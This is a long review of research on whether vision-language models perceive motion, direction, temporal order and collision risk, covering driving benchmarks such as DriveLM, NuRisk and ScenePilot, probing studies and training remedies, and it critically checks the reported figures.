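Qwen3-VL's answers matched the pixels, while Molmo2's matched the codes. Changing only the codes switched Molmo2's usual answer from the backward event to the forward one, even though the frames had not shown that order. On TempCompass, PerceptionLM fell between the two but was closer to Molmo2.

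The evidence is stronger for Molmo2 than for Qwen3-VL. On TempCompass questions about change, Molmo2 4B gave the correct forward answer 96.5% of the time with or without the conflict. Qwen3-VL's results were mixed, partly because many of those questions can be answered from a single frame. On the questions that needed several frames, the 8B version's answers tended to follow the pixels, but the 4B version's answers showed no tendency either way.

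Molmo2's design explains much of its behaviour. Its visual tokens can all draw on one another regardless of order, so a frame's position in the sequence makes little difference in itself, and the codes carry most of the information about order. Giving each reversed frame its old code therefore comes close to restoring the original video. Another of Rahman's tests supports this explanation. Restoring the original codes to shuffled frames raised Molmo2 4B's accuracy from 54.5% to 71.5%, close to its normal 72.8%. In Qwen3-VL, a token can draw only on those before it, so the order in which frames arrive still has an effect when the codes are restored. Restoring them raised Qwen3-VL 4B's accuracy only from 55.8% to 61.1%, compared with its normal 71.0%.

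Molmo2 described backwards clips correctly in most cases when the pixels and the codes agreed, as they do in ordinary video, so these results don't mean that it fails to detect movement there. Rahman also says that the conflict test does not estimate how often a model goes wrong in normal use. The test does show that two models can get similar scores in different ways and so be vulnerable to different faults. If a software error scrambled the codes but left the frames in order, Molmo2 would lose nearly as much accuracy as if the frames were scrambled, while Qwen3-VL would lose only 3 to 6 points.

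The test requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot run it on closed models. All seven models that Rahman tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models may balance the two sources differently.

### Driving questions without the road

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of this kind for driving. It tested 12 VLMs on questions from DriveLM, a widely used set based on footage from cars. The models saw clear images, images damaged in 15 ways (for instance, by fog, darkness or a failed camera) and plain black images.

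A typical question gives the position of a vehicle or pedestrian in the image and asks whether it is going ahead, turning left or turning right. The results for 200 such questions were as follows.

| | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
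| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

"Going ahead" was the right answer to half of the questions, and LLaVA-1.5 gave it every time. With clear images, the best model scored only 10 points higher than that, so several models' scores had little room to fall when the image was blacked out. People scored 93.3% on a smaller sample. Three models lost more than 20 points without an image, so not all VLMs ignore the images. But these drops show only that the images affected the three models' answers, since even with clear images they scored at most 10 points higher than a model that always gave the same answer.

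Coordinates in the question could also help a model guess the answer, because a vehicle at certain points in the front camera's view is usually going straight. When Xie and colleagues marked the object with a red box instead of giving coordinates, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 56.0% with the image and 50.0% without it, when it defaulted to "going ahead".

Damaged images produced similar results. People became much less accurate, but Qwen2-VL 7B stayed between 54.5% and 60.0% under all 15 kinds of damage. Its steady accuracy is not good evidence of robustness, because it also scored 56.5% on black images. When the question mentioned the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds, by up to 14 points, and some models began to reply that they could not tell how the object was moving, which would be more useful in a warning system than a confident guess.

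Training on unbalanced data makes it easier for a model to answer without watching the video. In the original DriveLM questions about what the camera car will do, 78.6% of the answers were "going ahead", and the questions about other road users were similarly unbalanced. A model the researchers fine-tuned on DriveLM scored over 90% on the questions about other road users without any visual information. Xie and colleagues chose a more balanced sample for their own test, but kept "going ahead" as the most common answer because it is what traffic does most often.

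On a second driving set, where the task was to predict the right action, replacing the images with black ones lowered the F1 scores of all four models. One fell from 29 to 15 on a scale of 100, while another, already below 16, hardly changed. Three of the four had exactly the same score with black images, which suggests that they gave the same stock answer.

The audit is less informative about motion than its subject might suggest. Models normally received a single frame, and Xie and colleagues removed questions that depended on a long stretch of earlier footage. In an early version of the study, they explain that they preferred questions GPT-4o could answer correctly from one frame. The test therefore probably left out pedestrians whose next move was evident only from the preceding seconds of footage.

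The study also tested one model, Qwen2-VL 7B, with earlier frames added. With two earlier frames, its score rose from 59.0% to 61.0%, a difference of four questions. With three black frames it scored 51.5%, compared with 56.5% for one, so the advantage of seeing the road grew from 2.5 points to 9.5, mostly because the black-frame score fell. The extra frames may have shown the model how the vehicle was moving, or just given it a better view of which way the vehicle was facing. Shuffling the frames would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this.

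## How well models see direction, speed and order

In the kerb example, the walking child is in the most danger but hardly moves across the picture. The walking child and the standing child both start 5.7 degrees to the side of the car's heading. After one second the walking child is still at 5.7 degrees, while the standing child has drifted out to 10.6 degrees.

The angle depends on the ratio of two distances, and it holds steady because both shrink in proportion. The walking child needs 2.1 seconds to cover the 3 m to the line of the car's centre, and the car needs 2.2 seconds to cover the 30 m to the child, so both distances reach zero at about the same moment and the car hits the child.

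Comparing the child with something fixed separates the three cases, but size does not, because the child looks about 86% taller after one second in all of them. A lamp post beside the child's starting point would drift outwards in the image together with the standing child, while the walking child would lag behind it. At 0.2 seconds, when the warning is due, that lag is only about 10 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. In a frame shrunk to 384 pixels, the input size of one widely studied open model, it is 2 pixels.

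The direction a person moves in the picture can therefore differ from the direction they move on the street. The standing child moves outwards in the picture, away from the road, without taking a step. Most tests of motion avoid this problem by using a stationary camera, and many models have done poorly even on those.

### One shape, four directions

Lee and colleagues made clips in which a single circle, triangle or square moves left, right, up or down across a plain background. Each model saw eight frames and chose from the four directions, listed in random order, so guessing would score 25%. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 27.6%, GPT-4o 46.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best model, 69.5%. Models that failed could still recognise the object's appearance, such as its colour. The researchers call the failure "directional motion blindness".

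The larger LLaVA-Video-72B still scored only 36.5%. The researchers tried to help the smaller version by colouring the edges of the frame, writing "Left" and "Right" on them, and telling the model to compare the object's first and last positions. The best combination of these hints helped little, raising its score to 34.7%. The model scored 19.7% when it answered in its own words, so the multiple-choice format does not explain the poor results.

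A shortage of suitable training examples may be part of the cause. Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the 5.7 million question-and-answer pairs in LLaVA-Video's training set depend on the direction of movement. The true share is probably lower, because GPT-4o classified the pairs. When people checked its classifications on a similar set, fewer than one in five of the pairs it had labelled directional actually depended on direction.

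### What a linear probe can recover

The researchers used linear probes to find out where the direction was getting lost. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. It scores each direction with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the direction with the highest score. A method this simple can succeed only if the activations already separate the four directions fairly cleanly.

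Lee and colleagues trained probes at successive stages of LLaVA-Video-7B and tested them on clips they had not seen:

| Stage | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder | 99.8% |
| Output of the projector | 96.5% |
| Visual tokens inside the language model | 98.1% |
| Last position before the answer | 95.3% |
| The model's own answer | 27.6% |

Information about direction was still present just before the model answered, but the model failed to connect it to the right option. In all nine models that the researchers probed, the probe identified direction more accurately than the model did. The gap was smallest in Qwen3-VL-4B, where the probe scored 97.8% and the model 66.6%.

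The first figure in the table is weaker evidence than the 95.3%. LLaVA-Video's encoder processes each frame separately, so it records where the object is in each frame but cannot register movement, and the probe compares those positions. The 95.3% comes from a point where the language model itself has already gathered information from all eight frames.

A probe also has the advantage of being trained on the same kind of clip it is tested on. When the researchers trained one on the projector's output for plain shapes, its accuracy averaged 42.8% on clips with either photographed objects or real backgrounds, and was 28.5%, close to chance, on clips with both. The way the projector's output encodes direction seems to change with the look of the clip, which would make it harder for a language model to learn one rule for reading it. The accuracy of Zhou's excavator classifier similarly fell almost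 to chance on unedited photographs.

### Training on moving shapes

Lee and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, which was to fine-tune LLaVA-Video-7B on 100,000 synthetic clips of moving and stationary shapes. The model's score on plain shapes rose to 99.7%, but its score on photographed objects in front of real scenes reached only 61.0%.

The researchers traced the shortfall to a weak signal. For each direction of motion, they averaged the activations just before the answer and subtracted the average over all directions. The difference pointed much the same way for every kind of clip, but it was about half as large on the hardest clips as on plain shapes. Boosting it raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points, but this was useful only as a diagnosis, because they had to know the right answer to choose which signal to boost.

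They then designed an extra training objective, DeltaDirect, to strengthen the signal before it reaches the language model. For each pair of neighbouring frames, it takes the change in the projector's output, averaged over the picture:

δ = average of (*F*₂ − *F*₁),

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the visual tokens for the first and second frame. A small added layer uses δ to predict an arrow showing which way the object moved. Training penalises the squared distance between the predicted arrow and the true one, on top of the usual penalty for wrong answers. The researchers remove the added layer afterwards, so the finished model runs exactly as before.

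The table shows the results in percent. The real videos come from three existing collections, and none of them were in the extra training data.

| | Chance | Original model | Trained on shapes | With DeltaDirect | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shapes | 25.0 | 27.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 58.1 |
| Photographed objects, real backgrounds | 25.0 | 25.8 | 61.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| All four synthetic types | 25.0 | 25.9 | 79.3 | 85.9 | 53.5 |
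| Real: objects pushed or pulled | 50.0 | 52.2 | 72.0 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Real: people walking or running | 50.0 | 50.3 | 67.9 | 74.6 | 69.4 |
| Real: mixed motion questions | 19.0 | 26.8 | 35.8 | 38.1 | 25.6 |
| All real videos | 39.7 | 43.1 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 53.6 |

The row on people covers the case closest to traffic. The original model could not tell whether a person was walking left or right, even though a single frame usually shows which way the person is facing.

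DeltaDirect brought the total gain on real video to 21.4 points, but ordinary training on shapes accounts for 15.5 of them. Averaged over all seven tests, the extra objective raised LLaVA-Video's score by 6.3 points and LLaVA-OneVision's by 0.8, but lowered mPLUG-Owl3's by 1.4. Training also had a side effect. When asked about a hand placing cheese on a sandwich, the retrained model added that the hand was moving clockwise, which the video did not clearly show.

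The method would need changes before it could help with the child at the kerb. The true arrow always has the same length, so it does not show speed. The walking child also shifts by only about one pixel in the first second, which leaves almost no movement for the arrow to represent. And because δ averages over the whole picture, the outward drift of the street would outweigh any one pedestrian's movement. Lee and colleagues say their work does not cover camera movement, depth or several moving objects.

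Another approach is to replace the encoder with one trained on video, not only on still images. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model of this kind. On TOMATO, the source of the mixed motion questions in the table, the model scored 53.5%, against at most 36.5% for others in its size class. It answered correctly for both the original and the reversed or mirrored version of a clip about half the time, while no other open model of that size did so more than 35.4% of the time. The encoder may not explain the whole difference, since the models also differ in other ways.

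### Forwards or backwards

Judging direction in time is harder still. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if three-second clips of everyday scenes were playing forwards or backwards. The test used 212 clips, each shown both ways. They show people and vehicles moving ahead, things falling, explosions, and hands dividing or assembling material.

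The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.1%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 60.1% and GPT-5 56.1%. People scored 89.2% overall and roughly 80% to 100% on each type of scene. The choice of clips raised the human score, because Matta and colleagues kept only those on which people in an earlier study had largely agreed. People averaged 77.6% on that study's full set, which includes back-and-forth movements that look natural in either direction.

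Most models tended to answer "forward", as Rahman's models did on reversed clips. GPT-4o answered "forward" for 87% of clips, and Qwen2-VL-7B did so for every clip. People share the bias to some extent. In the earlier study, they misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones.

More frames made little difference. GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% at 2 frames a second and 60.6% at 30. Longer reasoning didn't help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.1% at its lowest reasoning setting to 58.7% at its highest, a difference of about ten videos. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised an arm-wrestling match and explained how one normally unfolds, but missed that the losing arm was rising from the table and wrongly concluded that the clip was playing forwards.

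Fine-tuning two small models on up to 5,000 examples also left them at about 50%, which seems to conflict with the success of training on moving shapes. But Lee and colleagues used at least 20 times as many examples and adjusted more of the model. Their task was also simpler, because the movement alone gave the answer. To spot a reversed clip, a model must follow the movement and also know, for example, that snow does not rise back onto a roof.

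### Faces in the wrong order

Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, shuffled the frames of face videos. They compared eight VLMs with two specialist video classifiers on two sets of videos, one with seven emotions and one with eleven. The table gives some F1 scores for the seven-emotion set.

| | Frames in order | Frames shuffled |
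|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| HiCMAE (specialist) | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both specialists' scores fell by about 15% to 16% on each collection. The VLMs' scores changed by less than 5% in 13 of 16 comparisons, and the largest loss was 9%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that VLMs treat a video as a "bag of frames", a set of pictures in no particular order.

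The evidence supports only the conclusion that these models made little use of order on this task, and they may not have needed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher on shuffled frames than both specialists did on ordered video, presumably because a smile is recognisable whenever it appears. The specialists had also trained on ordered video, so their scores may have fallen on shuffled clips partly because such clips were unfamiliar.

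Sparse sampling is another possible reason. Brief facial expressions last between a quarter and half a second, so a model sampling one frame a second often misses them entirely, and shuffling the frames cannot remove information they don't contain. Qwen2.5-VL did better at 5 frames a second than at 1, but its score dropped as the rate rose further, eventually falling below its score at 1.

The researchers had more success when they asked the model to describe the movement in the gaps between its widely spaced frames, then gave it those descriptions along with the frames. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 from 0.46 to 0.48 on seven emotions and from 0.24 to 0.27 on eleven. These small gains suggest that a model can sometimes use movement better when it is described in text. A child's glance towards an approaching car can be as brief as these expressions.

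### Naming a motion without its direction

Models did much better on a simple test from research on computer interfaces. In *Beyond Screenshots*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed nine models animations of a square and asked them to choose whether it was moving, rotating, changing size, changing colour, fading, blurring or changing shape. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were right every time.

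These scores are compatible with directional motion blindness because the questions were only about the type of motion. Two frames of a square in different places show that it moved, whichever frame came first. Growing and shrinking both count as a change of size. To say that the square moved left, a model must also work out which position came first and connect that to the word "left".

GPT-5 scored 100% on types of motion in this test and 56.1% on the direction of time in the arrow-of-time test. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised "move" in 70% of trials, and scored 69.5% on the direction of plain shapes and 49.5% on the direction of time.

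This account does not explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the direction of time but recognised "move" in only one trial out of ten, usually answering that the square was fading. The interface test also provides little evidence of how robust the ability is, because it used only a few very clean animations, and each model's ten trials per type differed only in the order of the options.

Models did worse on 300 animations from real apps and websites. The best model identified an animation's purpose 64% of the time. When a password box shook briefly to reject a wrong password, five of the nine models either missed the movement or described something that wasn't there. Models also made errors when the animated area was small. As with the faces, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when movement was described in words. When Liang and colleagues gave it a written description of each movement, the average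 rating of its interpretations rose from 3.15 to 3.50 out of 5. Superimposing recent frames as a fading trail did not help by itself.

### Models released in 2026

Later models make more use of order, at least when the questions require it. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models, most of them from 2026, on simulated clips of up to ten seconds. The questions include which way a gear turns, which gear is slowest, and where a hidden cup went, and the simulations provide exact answers.

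To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers rescaled accuracy with the formula

(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *a* is a model's accuracy and *b* is the accuracy of always choosing the same letter. Zero therefore means no better than a fixed answer. Shuffling 16 frames cost Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 10.6 points on this scale and Gemma-4-31B 10.1. The smaller Gemma-4-12B lost only 1.5, but it had little to lose, having scored about 15 on the full video.

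Some of that loss may be unrelated to following movement. With shuffled clips, the two larger models also scored 7 to 9 points lower on questions that did not require motion, possibly because the clips no longer ended with their final state.

The best model overall, Qwen3.6-27B, was right on 61.1% of a sample on which three people averaged 91.2%. It could count how many times a cup moved but then lose track of where the cup had gone. The researchers turned off the eleven models' reasoning step where the software allowed it, so the scores may understate what the models can do with more time. Most models did worst on questions about what would happen if something in the scene were different. Eight of the eleven scored within about 6 points of what they would have got by always giving the same answer.

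Predicting the result of a movement is difficult even for one of the strongest recent models. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to imagine a movement and then answer questions about the resulting scene, such as which object is nearer. It was less accurate when the movement changed the correct answer, and some of its wrong answers would have been right before the movement. This gap disappeared when the model was shown the outcome. People make the same kind of error to a greater degree. In real scenes, movements longer than 15 cm lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 4.4 points.

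*ReactHuman* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) put seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in control of a simulated humanoid. Each model saw about 0.6 seconds of an object falling, sliding or swinging, then had to plan where to move the robot's hands. Even when a model correctly chose to catch the object, its planned hand position could be about a metre off. Part of that error may come from converting camera views into positions in the room, which is a separate skill from judging speed.

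Some objects were disguised, such as a foam anvil and a steel apple. Across 280 decisions, the models' answers expressed no doubt about any object's material or weight. The researchers take this as evidence that models rely on appearance more than motion. That conclusion is too harsh for some scenes, because a foam anvil falls as fast as an iron one in a simulation without air resistance.

### Motion seen from a moving car

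*ViSTR-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can allow for camera movement. Two tasks used footage from Waymo's self-driving cars. In one, models had to judge whether a vehicle marked with a box was really moving, and in the other, which of two marked vehicles was faster. A third task, on other footage, was to identify which way a person was turning while the viewpoint changed. Every question had two options, and the researchers removed questions that could be answered from a single frame or by common sense. The last row of the table shows the score for always giving the more common answer.

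| | Is it moving? (112 questions) | Which is faster? (84) | Which way is the person turning? (145) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 67.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% | 40.5% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 52.4% | 50.3% |
| Most common answer | 64.3% | 59.5% | 53.1% |

The best score in the table for judging whether a vehicle was moving beats the fixed answer by only four questions. GPT-5.4 did clearly better than a fixed answer on the other two tasks, but only with reasoning on. Reasoning raised its score by 19 points on the task about the turning person but lowered it by 9 points on whether a vehicle was moving. Reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on any of the three tasks.

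GPT-5.4 with reasoning was better at comparing two vehicles' speeds than at telling whether one vehicle was moving. This may be because the camera's movement shifts both vehicles in the picture, so comparing them cancels some of it out. With only one vehicle marked, the model has to find its own fixed reference, such as the kerb or a parked car. The walking child presents the same problem, because the model has to use the lamp post as a reference and detect a difference of about 10 pixels in time.

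## Turning motion into a level of risk

A model that followed the walking child perfectly would still have to work out how dangerous the movement is. Engineers usually start from distance to collision, which is the gap left between two road users, and time to collision, which assumes that neither will change speed or direction. For one car following another, Gao, Piccinini and Betz (2025), in *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models*, define them as

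distance to collision = *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *L*

time to collision = (*x*₁ − *x*₂ − *L*) / (*v*₂ − *v*₁),

where *x*₁ and *v*₁ are the position and speed of the car in front, *x*₂ and *v*₂ are those of the car behind, and *L* is the length of a car. If a car doing 50 km/h is 20 m behind one doing 30 km/h, the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s, and the time to collision is 3.6 seconds.

Neither distance nor time to collision is enough alone. Two cars travelling 3 m apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, but they will crash if the front one brakes hard. A lorry closing at 30 m/s may still be 40 m away, but it will arrive in 1.3 seconds. According to *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026), most safety benchmarks for self-driving cars rely on time to collision, which treats risk as one-dimensional.

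### From measurements to labels

Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *NuRisk*, used both measures to give each road user near a car a risk level from 0 (collision) to 5 (negligible risk). Their benchmark, from the Technical University of Munich, draws on 1,850 recorded drives and 1,000 simulated ones chosen because they are dangerous. The group's code repository, TUM-AVS's *NuRisk*, sets these limits:

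| Level | 0 (collision) | 1 (extreme) | 2 (high) | 3 (medium) | 4 (low) | 5 (negligible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.3 m | 3 m | 5 m | no limit |
| Time to collision below | 0.15 s | 0.65 s | 1.15 s | 3 s | 5 s | no limit |

A program scores four quantities against these limits: the distance along the road, the distance to the side, and the time to collision in each of those directions. In the published examples, it averages the two distance scores and the two time scores separately, then averages the results and rounds down.

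The next table applies that rule to the three children at the kerb. The car is 30 m away and travelling at 50 km/h, and each child is 2 m from the edge of the car's path.

| | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the road (30 m) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance to the side (2 m) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time along the road (2.2 s) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time to the side | 5 (never) | 3 (1.4 s) | 2 (0.7 s) |
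| Risk level | 4 (low) | 3 (medium) | 3 (medium) |

The standing child has no sideways speed, so the sideways time to collision is infinite and the label is "low risk". The label would be the same whether the child was holding a parent's hand or about to chase a ball. The labels are based on positions and speeds in the last frame, not on intent or what happened next in the recording.

The rule also gives the walking child, whom the car will hit, the same level as the running child, whom it will miss. A better physical measure, which would separate them, is how close the car will come to each child. If nobody changes speed or direction, the middle of the car's front will pass 3 m from the standing child, 3.4 m from the running child and 2 cm from the walking one. Some engineers use this closest distance, and the time until it is reached, in place of time to collision. These measures still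 cannot distinguish a child who will stay on the kerb from one who is about to step off.

The scoring also handles vehicles in the same lane poorly. In one published example, a car 8.5 m behind is closing at 6.4 m/s and will hit in 1.3 seconds. In another, a car 3.7 m behind is dropping back at 2 m/s. Both get level 2, "high risk". Because neither car is off to one side, the program sets the sideways distance and time to zero, and both of these measures score 0. With equal weights, a car directly behind can never get a safer level than 2, however far back it is.

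### Drawings in place of camera images

NuRisk shows models bird's-eye drawings of the road instead of the view from the car. The drawings show the car in blue and other road users as coloured shapes. Gao and colleagues wanted to test reasoning about movement separately from the ability to see, because a model that fails on camera footage may have missed something in poor light or behind a parked van.

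The drawings remove several difficulties of the kerb example. Distances are to scale and the car is the fixed reference, so the change in another vehicle's position between frames shows its movement relative to the car. A model does not need a lamp post as a landmark to correct for the movement of its own camera.

The public dataset, *Nurisk ICRA2026*, poses other difficulties. Each question is about one road user, identified by number, and comes with a strip of five frames taken half a second apart. The model has to find the right shape in drawings that the researchers shrank to fit token limits. The frames cover a radius of about 30 m, so the child at the kerb would be at the very edge.

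Small errors in position also become large errors in time to collision. Suppose a vehicle is 7 m away and closing at 2 m/s, so the time to collision is 3.5 seconds. If a model misjudges each position by up to half a metre and compares two neighbouring frames, half a second apart, its speed estimate could be off by 2 m/s either way. Its estimate of the time to collision could then be anywhere from 1.75 seconds to infinity. Comparing the first and last frames, two seconds apart, narrows the range to between 2.8 and 4.7 seconds. A model therefore has to use the whole sequence to get close to the right level of risk.

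Even that may not be possible for some questions. Several of the published answers list a position for the road user only in the last frame, yet the label depends on its speed. If the road user is missing from the earlier drawings too, the images don't show how fast it is moving. Another answer puts a vehicle 5.4 m behind the car in the fourth frame and 7.3 m ahead of it in the fifth. That would require a relative speed of about 25 m/s along the road, but the answer gives 2 m/s. Errors like this may be rare, but they would lower the score of a model that read the drawings correctly.

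### Accuracy with and without measured motion

The researchers tested models with drawings alone and then with the vehicles' positions, speeds and accelerations added as text. They also compared a plain prompt that asked for the risk level with a fuller one that explained the safety measures and their thresholds. The table shows how often three models gave the correct level.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
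|---|---|---|---|
| One drawing, plain prompt | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Five drawings, plain prompt | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Five drawings, thresholds | 33% | 20% | 12% |
| One drawing, thresholds and measured motion | 91% | 20% | 18% |
| Five drawings, thresholds and measured motion | 92% | 16% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 33% with five drawings and the thresholds, and no other model did better from images alone. GPT-5 Mini scored 30% with the plain prompt and 25% with the thresholds.

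Random guessing among six levels would score about 17%, so Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than chance with the plain prompt. That prompt didn't define the boundaries between levels, so the low score is little evidence of whether the model could see motion. The fair comparison is between 33%, with the thresholds in the prompt, and 92%, with both the thresholds and the measured motion.

Four extra drawings added one percentage point once the measurements were in the text. The study did not test a single drawing with the thresholds but without the measurements, so it is unclear how much of the 33% came from seeing movement rather than from seeing which vehicles were close.

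Some of it may not have come from the drawings. The paper describes its risk levels as balanced, but according to the caption of its chart, most road users are at level 4 or 5. If the test questions have the same mix, always answering with the more common of those two levels would score more than 25%. The paper does not report the score of a fixed answer.

### What the 92% measures

The results seem to suggest that the models can reason about risk but cannot extract motion from images. The claim about reasoning is well supported for Gemini. When the text included the measurements, Gemini applied the thresholds correctly nine times out of ten, so it must have understood the prompt. With drawings alone, it lacked the distances and speeds.

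The 92% is much weaker evidence of reasoning about risk. The researchers' program computed the labels from positions and speeds, and the text supplied the same quantities. The model only had to divide distances by speeds, look up the results in a list of thresholds and combine the scores. A short program given the same numbers would score 100%. Gemini's mistakes were also large. Its average error across all answers was 0.20 levels, but only about 8% of the answers were wrong, so those were off by about two and a half levels on average.

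In an earlier test by the same group, accuracy depended heavily on the form of the numbers the models received. Gao, Piccinini and Betz gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro written descriptions of 100 simulated collisions, without images, and asked which vehicle the car would hit. All three models scored below 25% when the text gave each vehicle's map position, heading, speed and acceleration. Accuracy rose to about 75% when positions and speeds were relative to the car, and to over 90% when the text included already calculated distances and times to collision.

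The models scored low even though they had exact measurements of the motion. They struggled to convert map coordinates into a view from the car, which is a problem of geometry rather than vision. A model that reads the NuRisk drawings accurately could still fail at a similar step. The test could not measure false alarms because every scenario contained a collision.

The measured motion hardly helped the two small open models at first, but telling InternVL3-8B to work step by step raised its score with one drawing from 20% to 39%. Gao and colleagues blame the small models' limited capacity for long text. The gain from working step by step is further evidence that the calculation itself was also part of the problem.

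A cleaner test, which NuRisk did not include, would give a model each vehicle's position every half second but not its speed. If accuracy stayed near 92%, that would show that the model can work out motion from positions and that its trouble with drawings comes from reading them.

Supplying the measurements is practical in a car, because radar and tracking software already estimate the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Some pedestrian-prediction systems also pair a VLM with a separate motion model. But the VLM is unnecessary if the aim is only to calculate these risk levels. It might help by judging things the formula omits, such as where a child is looking, though NuRisk's drawings and labels also leave those out.

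### Training a model on the labels

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50,000 of their examples. When the model was given only drawings, its accuracy rose from 14% to 41%, higher than either Gemini model achieved with images. Its average error was about one level.

Gao and colleagues also asked the models for the underlying distances and times. The fine-tuned model was within half a metre for 34% of distances along the road and 26% of those to the side, and within half a second for 27% and 26% of the corresponding times. They report that the commercial models scored zero on all four measures, and conclude that their model has learned the causal relationship between movement and risk.

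That conclusion is too strong. About two thirds of the model's distances and three quarters of its times were outside the tolerance. The training examples also include the thresholds and the calculation, so some of the gain may come from learning the rule and how often each risk level occurs. The commercial models' scores of zero are also doubtful, because many vehicles are directly ahead or behind, and a model that always guessed a sideways distance of zero would get those right. The commercial models may have left the figures out or given them in a form that the scoring software could not read.

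Response time is another obstacle. The fine-tuned model took 10.2 seconds to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 142 m. Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 45 seconds at its most accurate.

### Results that cannot all be right

Some of NuRisk's published figures contradict one another. The risk levels are whole numbers, so every wrong answer is off by at least one level, and the average error cannot be smaller than the share of wrong answers. In one row, InternVL3-8B has an accuracy of 0.19 and an average error of 0.33. With 81% of its answers wrong, its average error should be at least 0.81. Among the 28 results for drawings alone, all four for InternVL3-8B and all four for Qwen-VL-Plus have this contradiction.

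Unreadable answers might explain this, if the researchers counted them as wrong when calculating accuracy but left them out of the average error. In that case, at most 28% of the answers in the InternVL3-8B row would have been readable.

That explanation fails for one of Gemini 2.5 Flash's results, because the reported average error of 1.23 levels and weighted kappa of 0.89 cannot both describe the same set of answers. Weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of ratings, with 1 for a perfect match and heavier penalties for larger errors. For whole-number levels, an average error of 1.23 means an average squared error of at least 1.69. On a scale from 0 to 5, a kappa of 0.89 means an average squared error of at most about 1.55.

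The paper does not explain the conflicts, and the *NuRisk* project page repeats the same figures. The code's description covers building the dataset and training the model but mentions no program for scoring answers. The accuracies of 33% and 92% do not contradict each other, and the gap between them is too large for a minor scoring error to explain. Comparisons between models are less reliable, especially those based on average error or kappa.

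### Estimating distance from a camera

A camera image has no scale, so a model has to estimate distances before it can calculate a time to collision. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ScenePilot-Bench, a benchmark based on online driving videos from 63 countries and regions. Some of the benchmark's scores, out of 100, are below.

| | Risk level | Distance from the car | Angle from the car | Next driving action |
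|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 49.6 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 57.6 | 25.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4 | 54.4 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 88.0 | 73.7 | 29.5 |

The researchers used a formula to convert distance and angle errors to scores, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. The smallest errors score 100, and as errors grow, the score falls steadily to 60 and then more steeply. If they applied the formula to each model's average error, GPT-5's 57.6 corresponds to an error of about 39% of the true distance, and the fine-tuned model's 88.0 to about 20%. For the child 30 m away, an error of 39% is nearly 12 m. Even with the car's exact speed, a model could then estimate the time to collision as anywhere between 1.3 and 3.0 seconds. The true distances are also estimates, which software derived from the video.

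The risk scores are much better, but they measure agreement with another VLM's labels. Qwen2-VL-72B labeled the risk in each five-second clip from a single frame, so a model can score well without estimating any distance or speed.

The last column covers the camera car's own movement over the next three seconds, such as braking or turning left. Fine-tuning helped less here than with distance. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the same model only on videos from China and tested it elsewhere. It still scored 89 or more on distance, but only about 12 to 13 on the next action. Local traffic customs may matter more for predicting what a driver will do than for judging how far away something is.

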